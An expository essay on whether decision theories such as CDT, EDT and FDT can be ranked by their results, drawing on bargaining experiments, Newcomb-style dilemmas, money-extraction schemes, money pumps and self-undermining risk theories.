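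When people bargain over money, experimenters don't know how much each person values it. Alvin Roth and his colleagues avoided this problem by having people bargain over lottery tickets. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), Roth and Murnighan gave one player a chance at a $20 prize and the other a chance at a $5 prize. The players divided 100 percentage points of probability, so a player with 40 points had a 40% chance of winning their own prize. If they failed to agree, neither could win. Anyone who maximises expected utility and cares only about their own prize wants as many points as possible, whatever their attitude to risk. The problem is therefore symmetric in utility, and both bargaining solutions give a 50–50 split.

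Roth and Murnighan varied what the players knew about each other's prizes. When the player with the $5 prize did not know the other player's prize, agreements clustered around 50–50. When that player knew both prizes, many pairs moved towards a 20–80 split in the $5 player's favour, which gives each player an expected $4. An even split would have given the $5 player an expected $2.50 and the other player $10. Nash's definition of the bargaining problem leaves out the sizes of the prizes, yet the players used them to decide what to expect. Schelling had predicted that people would use this sort of detail.

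These results count against the Nash solution as a general prediction about people, and they bear on the claim that a player can work out what to expect from the payoffs alone. They don't refute the Nash solution as a standard of rationality, because Harsanyi could say that the players were imperfectly rational, or that they cared about fairness and so had payoffs the experimenters did not record. They also don't show that 20–80 is the rational division.

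A follow-up by Roth and Schoumaker, *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1983), tested that claim more directly. Players with unequal prizes first bargained against computer programs that they believed were other people. Some of the programs settled at 50–50 and others at 20–80. When the players later faced opponents with the same experience, they tended to keep reaching the agreement they were used to. The game was the same for both groups, and each group's expectations were largely correct. A player with the larger prize who held out for an even division would have done well in the 50–50 group but probably won nothing in the 20–80 group.

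## Whether the correct theory can be found by its results

Harsanyi and Gauthier argued from premises about rationality to a single split, and A and B can each reject one of the premises. Results look harder to reject. If followers of one decision theory regularly get more of what they want than followers of another, that seems a good reason to adopt it, whatever one thinks of its premises. Gauthier used a test of this kind in *Morals by Agreement*, where he counted a disposition to choose as rational if its holder could expect no more utility from any other.

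Comparing theories by their results can settle a dispute only if the performance metric doesn't assume that one of the theories is correct. Philosophers have looked for such a metric mainly in Newcomb's problem, because followers of rival theories end up with very different amounts of money.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers leave Newcomb's problem far richer on average than two-boxers, and both sides can predict this before the game starts. One-boxers therefore ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart, a question that the philosopher David Lewis made the title of his 1981 paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?"

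Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. She fills the opaque box for people she expects to choose badly. A two-boxer who finds it empty never had a chance at the million, and would have left with nothing by taking only that box. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* gives the standard response that one-boxers do tend to do better, but not because their choice is better. A variant by the philosopher James Joyce makes the reply more persuasive. On Monday a psychologist stops you outside your bank, offers you $1,000, and says that on Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted that you would refuse. The million is already there or it isn't, so it is hard to see what refusing the $1,000 could achieve.

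Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that the predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, whatever the reason for it. A predictor who paid people for being irrational would create a quite different problem. Greene therefore reads Lewis's claim that the predictor "rewards irrationality" as saying only that the rewarded choice happens to be irrational. On that reading, the claim explains why two-boxers get less money to people who already think two-boxing is rational, but gives nobody else a reason to think it is rational. Greene advises two-boxers to accept openly that rational agents sometimes do worse.

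### Success as the standard

Greene finds that conclusion hard to accept. False beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all keep an agent from its goals, but it would be odd if its rationality did too. He proposes that decision theorists work like scientists who test medicines by varying the treatment and observing the effect on the disease. Decision theorists should vary something about the agent and work out how much of what the agent values this brings about. The trials are thought experiments in which the agent's beliefs match the real chances and it has unlimited time to calculate, so that neither error nor haste affects the outcome.

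The result depends on whether the experimenter varies the act or the decision theory. An experimenter who holds the prediction fixed and switches the agent from one box to two observes a gain of $1,000. But if the experimenter gives people different decision theories and lets the predictor examine them, those whose theory recommends one-boxing end up far richer. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks a person can reason causally throughout and still favour one-boxing. He argues for testing theories, because the question is how to make decisions well. *Coherent Care* makes a related distinction between advising an agent and designing one, and favours design as the better way to define a decision problem.

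The same test also counts against EDT in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The agent can already see whether the million is there and learns nothing more about it by choosing, so followers of EDT take both boxes, as followers of CDT do. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves out the million. Followers of a theory that required leaving the $1,000 behind, even with the million in plain view, would usually get the million.

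Greene also wants a good theory to handle a medical case. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it does not cause cancer, but that a single condition tends to cause both. Neither her choice nor her theory affects whether she has the condition, so by Greene's test she should smoke. EDT seems to advise against smoking, since it would be evidence that she has the condition, although some of EDT's defenders deny that the theory gives this advice.

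Supporters of FDT have relied heavily on such comparisons. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein used one against EDT in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). Yudkowsky and Soares later compared FDT with CDT and EDT across a series of dilemmas, and concluded that FDT does at least as well as the other two in every "fair" dilemma. In a fair dilemma, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that dilemma.

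The test has also shaped their theory. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation among researchers in the field, FDT and a related theory replaced Yudkowsky's "timeless" theory because the earlier one fails in dilemmas such as counterfactual mugging. In this dilemma, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs the agent $100. Agents who pay therefore do better on average than agents who refuse if results are counted from before the toss, but worse if they are counted from after the coin lands tails.

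Greene starts the experiment when an agent can adopt a decision theory, and counts everything that results causally from adopting it. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect it. Comparing winnings in that case would test whatever produced the agent, and Greene denies that this measures the agent's own rationality. FDT still recommends one-boxing there, because its recommendation doesn't depend on the order of events. So even someone who agrees that success is the standard can disagree with FDT's supporters about what counts as success.

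### Two ways to compare winnings

Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, examines the test through an imagined argument between two game-show contestants, Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. The transparent box holds $10,000, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictions are 90% reliable. Both contestants accept that one game may turn on luck, so they consider average winnings over many games. A habitual one-boxer will find the million in 90% of games and a habitual two-boxer in 10%. The averages are as follows:

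| Act | In games set up for a habitual one-boxer | In games set up for a habitual two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $910,000 | $110,000 |

Erica compares the winnings of one-boxers ($900,000) with those of two-boxers ($110,000). Chloe objects that one-boxers had more money in front of them. She compares the two acts within the same set of games and finds that two-boxing wins $10,000 more, both in the games one-boxers played and in the games two-boxers played.

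Their disagreement can be put in a formula. Let K stand for a possible state of the boxes, and let V(A, K) be the value of doing A in that state. The average return from doing A in the games that a habitual chooser of B would face is

R(A | B) = Σ Pr(K | B) × V(A, K),

where the sum runs over the possible states. Erica calls A irrational if R(A | A) is less than R(not-A | not-A). Chloe calls it irrational if R(A | A) is less than R(not-A | A). Erica's quantity R(A | A) is the expected value that EDT tells an agent to maximise, so her test always reproduces EDT's ranking. Chloe's test holds the contents of the boxes fixed and reproduces CDT's ranking in this game. If bargainer A follows CDT and bargainer B follows EDT, they can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about who did better.

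Erica cannot dismiss Chloe's appeal to fairness, because she needs a similar one. In an earlier round, each contestant saw two transparent cups. The right cup always held $10, and the left held $100 only if the predictor expected the contestant to leave the right one. Fred saw the $100, took it and left the $10. Erica saw an empty left cup and took the $10. Fred went home richer, but Erica says this was because he had a better choice, not because he was more rational. She thinks two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, beliefs and desires. That was true of her and Chloe with the boxes, but not of her and Fred with the cups. A follower of FDT would side with Fred and count his winnings in his favour.

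Chloe's comparison also has problems. In one game, the predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors she expects the contestant not to open, and she is right 80% of the time. People who habitually open the black door average $20 and would have averaged $80 with the white one. The reverse is true of people who habitually open the white door, so both choices fail Chloe's test. Chloe tries to fix this by evaluating strategies that mix the two acts, but her revised rule fails in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 only if the predictor expects the contestant to take Y. If the predictor is 90% reliable, someone who follows the revised rule takes X seven times out of eight and averages $11.25, while someone who always takes Y gets $20.

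Chloe concedes the point about the envelopes but continues to two-box. She eventually decides to judge a choice's rationality by the wealth it creates rather than by the wealth the chooser ends up with. This may be right, but she reaches it by looking for a measure that preserves her judgment about the boxes. The judgment supports the measure, so the measure can't give Erica an independent reason to accept the judgment.

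Caspar Oesterheld argues more generally in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that there is no agreed metric for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem, and that settling on one is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory. Someone with a plausible metric can easily find the plausible theory that goes with it, and vice versa. The lack of agreement so far doesn't prove that no neutral metric exists, but the attempts in Gallow's dialogue show why one is hard to find.

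### What counts as the agent

Comparisons between FDT and CDT raise a further difficulty, because the two theories may define the agent differently. One critic of these comparisons uses this difference to explain why followers of FDT cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma while followers of CDT defect. FDT identifies the agent with an algorithm, which the twin also runs, so a decision to cooperate is a decision for both. CDT identifies the agent with one physical individual, so the twin is somebody else. On this view, the theories address different problems, and their scores are not comparable.

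As an example, the critic invents a "genetic decision theory", which treats everyone with the same genes as one agent. Identical twins who follow it cooperate with each other in a prisoner's dilemma, so they do better than two followers of CDT. Their success doesn't show that an agent is a set of genes. A theory can easily score well on a problem if its proponents can define the agent to suit that problem.

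One could answer that the genetic theory makes a factual mistake that FDT does not. Identical twins often choose differently, and a twin who cooperated on genetic grounds could lose to one who reasoned another way. But two copies of a program do return the same output. The critic accepts this, but then FDT's conception of an agent is better because it predicts behaviour more accurately, regardless of the payoffs it earns. A follower of CDT can also be sure that her twin will do whatever she does, and still give this no weight because her choice does not cause the twin's.

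The critic thinks that if both theories adopt the same conception of an agent, the main remaining difference is whether to be updateless. They would still disagree about counterfactual mugging, where which theory wins more depends on whether the winnings are assessed before or after the coin toss.

### Schwarz's objections to FDT's scores

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions whether FDT's followers do better at all. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. Under CDT the person should pay, while under FDT they should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Among people who face the demand, those who follow CDT do far better.

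FDT's supporters can cite the blackmail that its followers avoid as a point in its favor, but someone who has already received a blackmail letter can't choose not to have received it. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes someone who has fallen from the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. According to "Floating Decision Theory", they should float to the ground. Everybody would prefer to float, but that doesn't support the theory, because floating is not an option.

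Schwarz allows that it makes sense to ask which theory an engineer should build into an agent to give it the best life overall. Avoiding blackmail counts in a theory's favor by that measure. But he argues that an FDT agent considers more than the effects of its own dispositions, because it evaluates an act by supposing that FDT recommends the act to everyone in the same situation, including people in the past.

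In his example, someone is deciding whether to have children. Having children would make them miserable, but they have reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they prefer a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having children. A follower of CDT remains childless and has a better life, so an engineer would choose CDT in this case.

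A commenter on the post objected that the case is inconsistent if father and child are certain to choose alike, since the same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation without end. Schwarz replied that he had meant only a strong correlation. In that version, a follower of CDT could be childless.

Schwarz also points out that an engineer can get some of FDT's advantages by giving a CDT agent different desires. A CDT agent with a vengeful streak will refuse to pay blackmail, and one who cares about a twin as much as about itself will cooperate. Since the agents in the original examples are selfish, this doesn't show that CDT is better for them. It does mean that the success of people who resist blackmail is only weak evidence that they follow FDT. Schwarz would prefer to score theories across many decision problems, regardless of how an agent came to face them. He thinks selfish followers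 of CDT generally win on that measure, but admits that he cannot prove his measure is the better one.

### Fair problems and tournaments

If no single problem can decide between the theories, perhaps a large collection can, provided it excludes rigged problems. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, we learn nothing about CDT's merits, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. Greene therefore counts only problems where rewards and punishments make no essential reference to an agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor responds to what people will choose, whichever theory leads them to choose it.

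This excludes the demon, but FDT's supporters need the stronger condition that the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma. Schwarz replies that "depends" can mean different things. If the behaviour only has to be evidence about the outcome, EDT will often win. If the outcome must depend on what the agent can affect, followers of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the agent cannot control what is in the opaque box. There may be a third reading on which FDT usually wins, but Schwarz thinks that only someone who already favoured FDT would choose it.

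Even if everyone agreed on which problems are fair, no theory could be best in all of them. *How can we compare decision theories?* shows how to construct a problem in which any given theory loses. Two theories might recommend different acts in some problem, say left and right. In a second problem, a predictor has simulated the agent in the first and put $1,000,000 in an envelope if the simulated agent went right. Another envelope always holds $1,000, and the agent may take only one. Followers of the theory that recommends right can get $1,000,000, while followers of the other theory can get only $1,000. If the predictor rewards going left instead, the result is reversed.

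A commenter replied that an agent could prepare for such predictors by estimating how common each kind is. This is sensible, but the ranking of theories then depends on those frequencies. The post concludes that one theory can be better than another only for a certain class of problems. Greene also suspects that no theory is best everywhere.

The organiser of a tournament between theories therefore has to decide how often each problem appears. Experiments in Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, show how much this can matter. They compared an ordinary agent, which assigns a probability to every possibility, with an agent that plans for the worst case when it has no basis for assigning one. Each agent repeatedly chose between two options. In risky worlds, the option with the better usual payoff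 occasionally caused an enormous loss.

When 99% of the worlds were risky but the ordinary agent assumed only 1% were, it fell short of the best possible policy by a median of about 610, compared with about 10 for the cautious agent. When only 1% of the worlds were risky and the ordinary agent knew this, its median shortfall was 0.4 and the cautious agent's was about 40. Which agent wins the tournament depends on which worlds the organiser includes and what the ordinary agent believes.

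The same is true of bargaining tournaments, since the other entrants are part of the problem. If every opponent claims either 5 or 3.75 of the ten units, A's policy of always claiming 6.25 beats always claiming 5 only when, as before, fewer than 20% of them claim 5. Anthony DiGiovanni makes the general point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that nobody can call one method of bargaining more effective without specifying whom its users will meet. B could accept A's tournament results and reply that different entrants would have produced a different winner.

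### Selection by resources

Events in the world might determine the weights that an organiser would otherwise have to choose. If agents who follow one theory keep gaining resources, they will eventually outnumber or overpower the rest, regardless of what philosophers think of the metric. Followers of every theory could observe this outcome.

DiGiovanni sees no clear pressure of this kind in favour of EDT or LDT. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem can commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes her prediction. CDT recommends this commitment because it causes the predictor to fill the box. Schwarz calls this advice uncontroversial, provided the commitment is binding. The agent then makes no decision when the boxes arrive and just carries out the plan. CDT agents can likewise bind themselves to resist exploitation or to keep mutually beneficial deals.

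A commenter objected that if followers of CDT must make themselves behave as LDT recommends, LDT has won. DiGiovanni replied that they need to behave that way only where the commitment influences what others do. Someone who faces counterfactual mugging without warning, and has made no earlier commitment, would lose $100 by paying and get nothing in return. Selection might work against LDT because agents who pay in such cases lose resources. The commenter answered that an agent could have committed early on to paying in all situations of this type, since it would profit on average.

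Edward McClennen proposed that agents should stick to plans they have resolved to follow. Greene objects that this helps in Newcomb's problem only if the agent hears about the prediction in advance, and in the usual version people learn of it when they see the boxes. A CDT agent who has made no suitable commitment takes both boxes and probably finds the opaque one empty, while an FDT agent needs no warning. Which agents get richer then depends on how often predictions come without warning and how often agents do worse by acting as though they had committed.

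Selection can also work through learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that bring more reward. A value-based learner estimates how much reward each action brings and favours the action with the highest estimate. According to Aryal and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) showed that such learners can converge only to ratifiable policies when the environment responds to the policy. A policy is ratifiable if its actions still look best once the environment has adjusted to it. The learners may therefore never settle on the policy that earns the most.

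A small version of Newcomb's problem from Aryal and colleagues shows how this can happen. The transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor responds to the learner's probability of one-boxing, not to each separate choice. At any given probability, taking both boxes earns the learner $1 more on average than taking one. The learner therefore shifts towards taking both, and the predictor fills the opaque box less often. If the predictor is 90% accurate, a learner that always takes both boxes averages $2, while one that always takes the opaque box alone would average $9. Here the learning process favours the behaviour CDT recommends even though one-boxers earn more.

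Other learning set-ups give other results. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported that basic learners in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned to choose the acts that maximise expected utility, a standard it contrasts with causal decision theory. Aryal and colleagues' agent compares whole policies instead of separate actions. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always one-boxing earns 10α on average and always two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so the agent one-boxes when α is above 0.55. But the programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Its success shows that an agent designed to maximise its policy's average return does so, and a two-boxer would dispute whether that is the right thing to maximise.

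### Taking money from causal decision theorists

A more direct challenge would be a trade in which followers of CDT knowingly lose money. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer designed one in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both parties believe her prediction is 75% accurate.

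The seller predicts at most one purchase, so at least one of the boxes contains $3. The buyer's probabilities that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so a follower of CDT buys it for $1. But the seller has probably predicted whichever box the buyer takes, so that box has only a 25% chance of being full. The buyer gets back 75 cents on average and loses 25 cents, so a follower of EDT doesn't buy.

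This is more awkward for CDT than Newcomb's problem, since the buyer could have avoided the loss by walking away. A defender can still reply much as Chloe did. When the seller expects a buyer to refuse, she fills both boxes, so people who reliably refuse usually pass up the chance to buy $3 for $1. On Chloe's first test, every option in this market is irrational, because habitual buyers would have done better with the other box and habitual refusers would have done better by buying. CDT's followers do lose money to this seller, but someone who rejects average winnings as the measure of rationality can reject it here too.

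Another reply is that the buyer can randomise. If the buyer picks a box by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict, the box is full at least half the time, and the buyer gains at least 50 cents on average. The scheme therefore works only if the buyer has no way to randomise or the seller can predict how the coin will land. Wavering between the boxes until they look equally good doesn't protect the buyer. Both boxes would then seem worth at least $1.50, so the buyer would still buy one, and a seller who could predict which one would still profit.

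Schwarz reports that some philosophers reject the assumption that makes the scheme work. They hold that people who are deliberating should not treat their own acts as evidence about the past. The buyer would then not regard choosing a box as a sign that it is empty, even knowing the seller's record. This defence would also make EDT recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A buyer who follows CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so the buyer pays the 20 cents. Refusing both offers would have cost nothing. The buyer can see this on Monday, but can't rely on refusing the boxes on Tuesday, when buying will look profitable. If the buyer could make a free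 and binding commitment on Monday to refuse the boxes, CDT would recommend it, and the seller would get nothing.

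## Other tests: intuitions, sure losses and self-approval

A follower of CDT who loses money to a clever seller can deny that the loss proves anything, because the two sides measure success differently. Philosophers also test a decision theory by comparing it with judgments about particular cases, looking for sequences of choices in which its followers are certain to lose, and asking whether someone who uses the theory would choose to keep using it. Each test eliminates some theories, but A and B need to know whether the remaining theories agree on what A and B should claim.

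### Judgments about cases

Anyone who thinks that one-boxing is plainly right in Newcomb's problem has a reason to reject CDT. The smoking case that Greene discussed has the opposite effect. In the version in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the shared cause is a gene. Smoking without getting cancer is worth 1, avoiding both is worth 0, smoking and getting cancer is worth −9, and getting cancer without smoking is worth −10. The agent puts the probability of cancer at 80% if it smokes and 20% if it doesn't. The expected values under EDT are:

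smoking: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

not smoking: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2.

So EDT seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. The agent smokes under CDT, because smoking adds 1 whether or not the agent gets cancer. Most people think the agent should smoke, and they count the case as evidence against EDT.

Defenders of EDT reply that the case is unrealistic. If the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire before choosing. The desire is already evidence of the gene, and acting on it adds no further evidence. The probability of cancer is then the same whether or not the agent smokes, so EDT recommends smoking too. This reply, known as the tickle defence, works only if the gene has an effect the agent can notice.

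The textbook has another awkward case for EDT. In a version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 95% of the time threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. An agent who follows EDT knows that it would take both boxes after learning the contents, whatever they were, and regards this as strong evidence that the box is empty. It therefore values being told at £51,000 and staying ignorant and one-boxing at £950,000, so it pays the £100,000 to stay ignorant.

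FDT matches the popular verdict in both of the main cases. Its followers one-box because the predictor models their decision procedure, and they smoke because the gene does not. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) doubts that the match is as good as it looks. He points out that if Scots tended to one-box and the English to two-box, a predictor could beat chance by knowing only where people came from. She would not be running anything like their decision procedure, so FDT would treat the correlation like the one in the smoking case and recommend two-boxing. Yet the intuition in favour of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how she makes her predictions.

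### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill's main objection to FDT relies on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this, since without uncertainty there are no expected values to argue about.

In his test case, the agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because her simulation of the agent predicted that the agent would take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. Nobody else is left in the universe, so no later choice depends on this one. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, but FDT recommends taking the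 left box. A follower of FDT reasons that if its procedure returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, and there would be no bomb.

The researcher Abram Demski defended this in a comment. He would assess a policy by its expected value before the agent sees the boxes, using the probabilities given in the problem. Agents with a policy of taking the right box almost always lose $100. Agents with a policy of taking the left box almost always lose nothing, but find a bomb in it once in 10²⁴ cases. The second policy is better on average unless burning to death is at least 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar. MacAskill's case describes the rare agent that has already found the bomb.

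MacAskill had objected that this standard gives the wrong answer even for a choice of sandwich. Someone who expected to prefer avocado but prefers hummus after tasting both should choose hummus. Demski replied that his standard gives the same answer, because the best plan beforehand is to choose whichever filling one turns out to prefer. An updateless agent departs from ordinary reasoning only when someone else has responded to its plan.

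Another defender of FDT used a bet much like counterfactual mugging to argue that Guaranteed Payoffs is a bad principle. A reliable predictor bets two of her dollars against one of the agent's on a fair coin, but when she loses, she pays only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs never pays and so never collects, while one who pays gains 50 cents per bet on average.

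CDT and EDT both satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, so the principle can't be used to choose between them, but it does matter to bargainers. Suppose A learns that B has irrevocably claimed 5 of the 10 units. A gets 5 by claiming 5 and nothing by claiming 6.25, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires A to claim 5. An updateless A might still claim 6.25 if that was part of a plan to discourage such commitments. If B calls this irrational because A is giving up 5 units, A can reply that B's standard rewards whoever commits first.

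DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that when judgments about cases conflict in this way, we shouldn't simply choose the theory that fits the most of them. He imagines a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game because playing seems intuitively right, and who then assigns high probabilities to winning because that would make playing sensible. The judgment that one should choose an act is a claim that there are good reasons for it, so the judgment can't also be one of those reasons. DiGiovanni would use such judgments only to find candidate reasons, which he would then assess separately. He traces the verdict on smoking to the idea that decisions are not about managing the news. He also feels strongly that one should cooperate with an exact twin, but the obvious reason, that the twin is certain to do the same, looks like managing the news.

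DiGiovanni accepts that a strong intuition may track reasons nobody has yet stated, but he thinks the evidence for this is weak where people get little feedback on whether their intuitions are right. Few people have had any practice making decisions that involve simulated twins. His method doesn't remove the disagreement, though. One of his examples of a compelling reason is that an act is preferable if it would certainly cause better consequences, which is close to the principle that FDT's supporters reject.

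### Money pumps and dominance

Nobody wants to lose money for certain, so an argument that a theory leads to sure losses seems not to rely on contested intuitions. The simplest such argument is the money pump. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) explains it with cyclical preferences. Suppose an agent prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Offered X or Y, it takes Y. It then pays $1 to exchange Y for Z, and another $1 to exchange Z for X. It has paid $2 to end up with X, which it could have taken for free at the start.

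A similar argument applies to rules for handling risk. *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025) describes two bookmakers who each sell a ticket for £1. One ticket pays £3 if a tennis player wins her match, and the other pays £3 if she loses, so buying both guarantees a profit of £1. The Maximin rule selects the act with the best worst case. It rejects each ticket because each could lose £1, and so misses the sure profit. No one who maximises expected winnings would reject both, because rejecting the first makes sense only if the probability of her winning is at most 1/3, and rejecting the second only if it is at least 2/3.

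In both examples the agent chooses a dominated sequence, meaning one that does worse than some alternative however things turn out. But CDT and EDT disagree about when dominance reasoning is valid. The textbook describes a student who notices that, whether she will pass or fail, she is better off not studying, because she has more fun. If she passes, the payoff is 5 without studying and 1 with it. If she fails, the payoffs are −2 and −8. Yet she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, so the expected value of studying is 0.1 and that of not studying is −0.6.

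Her mistake was to compare the acts as though her choice had no bearing on whether she passes. Dominance reasoning requires the states to be independent of the acts, which followers of CDT take to mean causally independent and followers of EDT take to mean probabilistically independent. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice. Followers of CDT therefore conclude that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, while followers of EDT think this argument repeats the student's mistake.

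### What good performance leaves open

"Winning isn't enough", an essay by Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, argues that even if everyone agreed that rational agents must avoid sure losses, most questions about rational choice would remain open. DiGiovanni's summary is that nobody can choose beliefs or a decision theory just by asking which perform best, because the dispute is about what it means to perform better under uncertainty.

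Arguments from sure loss show that an agent should behave as if it had some prior and some set of payoffs and maximised expected value, but not which prior it should have or that it must calculate with one. A does best to claim 6.25 if it is confident enough that B will give way, and 5 otherwise. A isn't open to a money pump in either case, so the test doesn't determine which amount A should claim.

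Clifton and DiGiovanni add that an agent can avoid sure losses without having precise probabilities. It might assign ranges, such as 10% to 50%, and use a rule to list the plans those ranges permit. It could then choose among them on other grounds, such as caution or moral scruples. A reader asked whether an agent that made a new list at every step could still end up with a dominated sequence. The reply was that it could, so the agent must also exclude plans that were dominated from its earlier point of view.

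Long-run performance provides only limited guidance. Some methods try several strategies, keep those that have done best, and eventually come close to the best possible results, but they need unlimited attempts and clear feedback. Clifton and DiGiovanni are concerned with decisions that can cause irreversible harm and whose most important effects nobody will observe. A guarantee about long-run results is little help with these decisions, and two parties who negotiate once are in a similar position.

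A good track record supports a method only in cases relevantly similar to the past ones. People may have good reason to trust their gut about a new acquaintance but not about the stock market, because they understand why it works in one setting and not in the other. Similarly, if A has often succeeded by claiming 6.25, this supports claiming it again only if B resembles A's earlier opponents. A could base that judgment on another track record, but would again have to assume that the past cases are relevant. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that justification must end in principles that people accept for reasons other than performance. Examples are Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. They don't claim there is an objective fact about which of these principles is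 best.

Some readers doubted that the essay had a real opponent, because they thought nobody believes that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to determine every choice. Others said that "winning" is a loose term that could include fitting the evidence or taking good advice. They seem to concede the main point, because a notion of winning that broad already contains the principles in dispute. Another reader defended winning as a guide in Newcomb's problem, arguing that a choice can affect which situations arise, so the outcomes that make two-boxing look dominant may never occur. But this assumes that a choice now can "affect" a prediction already made, which is the point on which CDT and LDT differ.

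### Theories that condemn their own choices

Sure-loss arguments also have a narrower fault, which Pettigrew compares to throwing away a tool because it did badly once. Suppose there is an even chance of meeting the two bookmakers who sell opposite tickets or two who both sell tickets on the player winning. Someone who always buys is certain to make £1 in the first situation, but will either gain £4 or lose £2 in the second. A very cautious person might always refuse, thinking it worth missing the sure £1 to avoid the possible £2 loss.

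To decide whether a theory's successes make up for its failures, we need a way to weigh them. Decision theories provide one, so Pettigrew proposes using the theory being tested. An agent who is unsure which decisions it will face uses the theory to choose among strategies, each of which specifies what to pick in every possible decision. The theory undermines itself if it rules out every strategy that follows its own advice.

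Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, show that many theories fail this test. Their main example uses a pattern of preferences described by the economist Maurice Allais:

| Option | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| 1B | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| 2A | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 2B | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B, because 1A is certain, but prefer 2B to 2A. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the options in each pair differ only in the first two columns, and those columns are the same in both pairs. Some philosophers and economists think it is reasonable and have devised theories that permit it by giving extra weight to risk.

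Now suppose an investor who follows such a theory has an 11% chance of having to choose between two investments, and otherwise receives £1m. Safe pays £1m. Risky pays nothing if a certain company goes bust, which has a probability of 1/11, and £5m otherwise. Suppose the theory favours Risky. The investor must leave instructions with a broker today. An instruction to pick Safe yields £1m for certain (option 1A). An instruction to pick Risky yields nothing with probability 1%, £5m with probability 10%, and £1m with probability 89% (option 1B). The investor prefers 1A and so tells the broker to pick Safe, but would pick Risky in person.

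A theory that favours Safe does no better. If the investor gets nothing when the choice doesn't arise, the two instructions match 2A and 2B, and the investor tells the broker to pick Risky. If the theory is indifferent between the investments, adding £1 to Risky's payoffs recreates the problem.

Expected utility theory avoids this in the form the statistician Leonard Savage gave it, in which the states of the world don't depend on the agent's acts. Let p(ω) be the probability of state ω and μ(D) the probability of facing decision D. A strategy s that picks the act s(D) has expected utility

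Σ μ(D) × Σ p(ω) × U(s(D), ω),

where the outer sum runs over decisions and the inner sum over states. The inner sum is the expected utility of the act picked in one decision. Someone who makes each inner sum as large as possible also makes the total as large as possible, so following the theory in every decision is the best strategy by its own standard.

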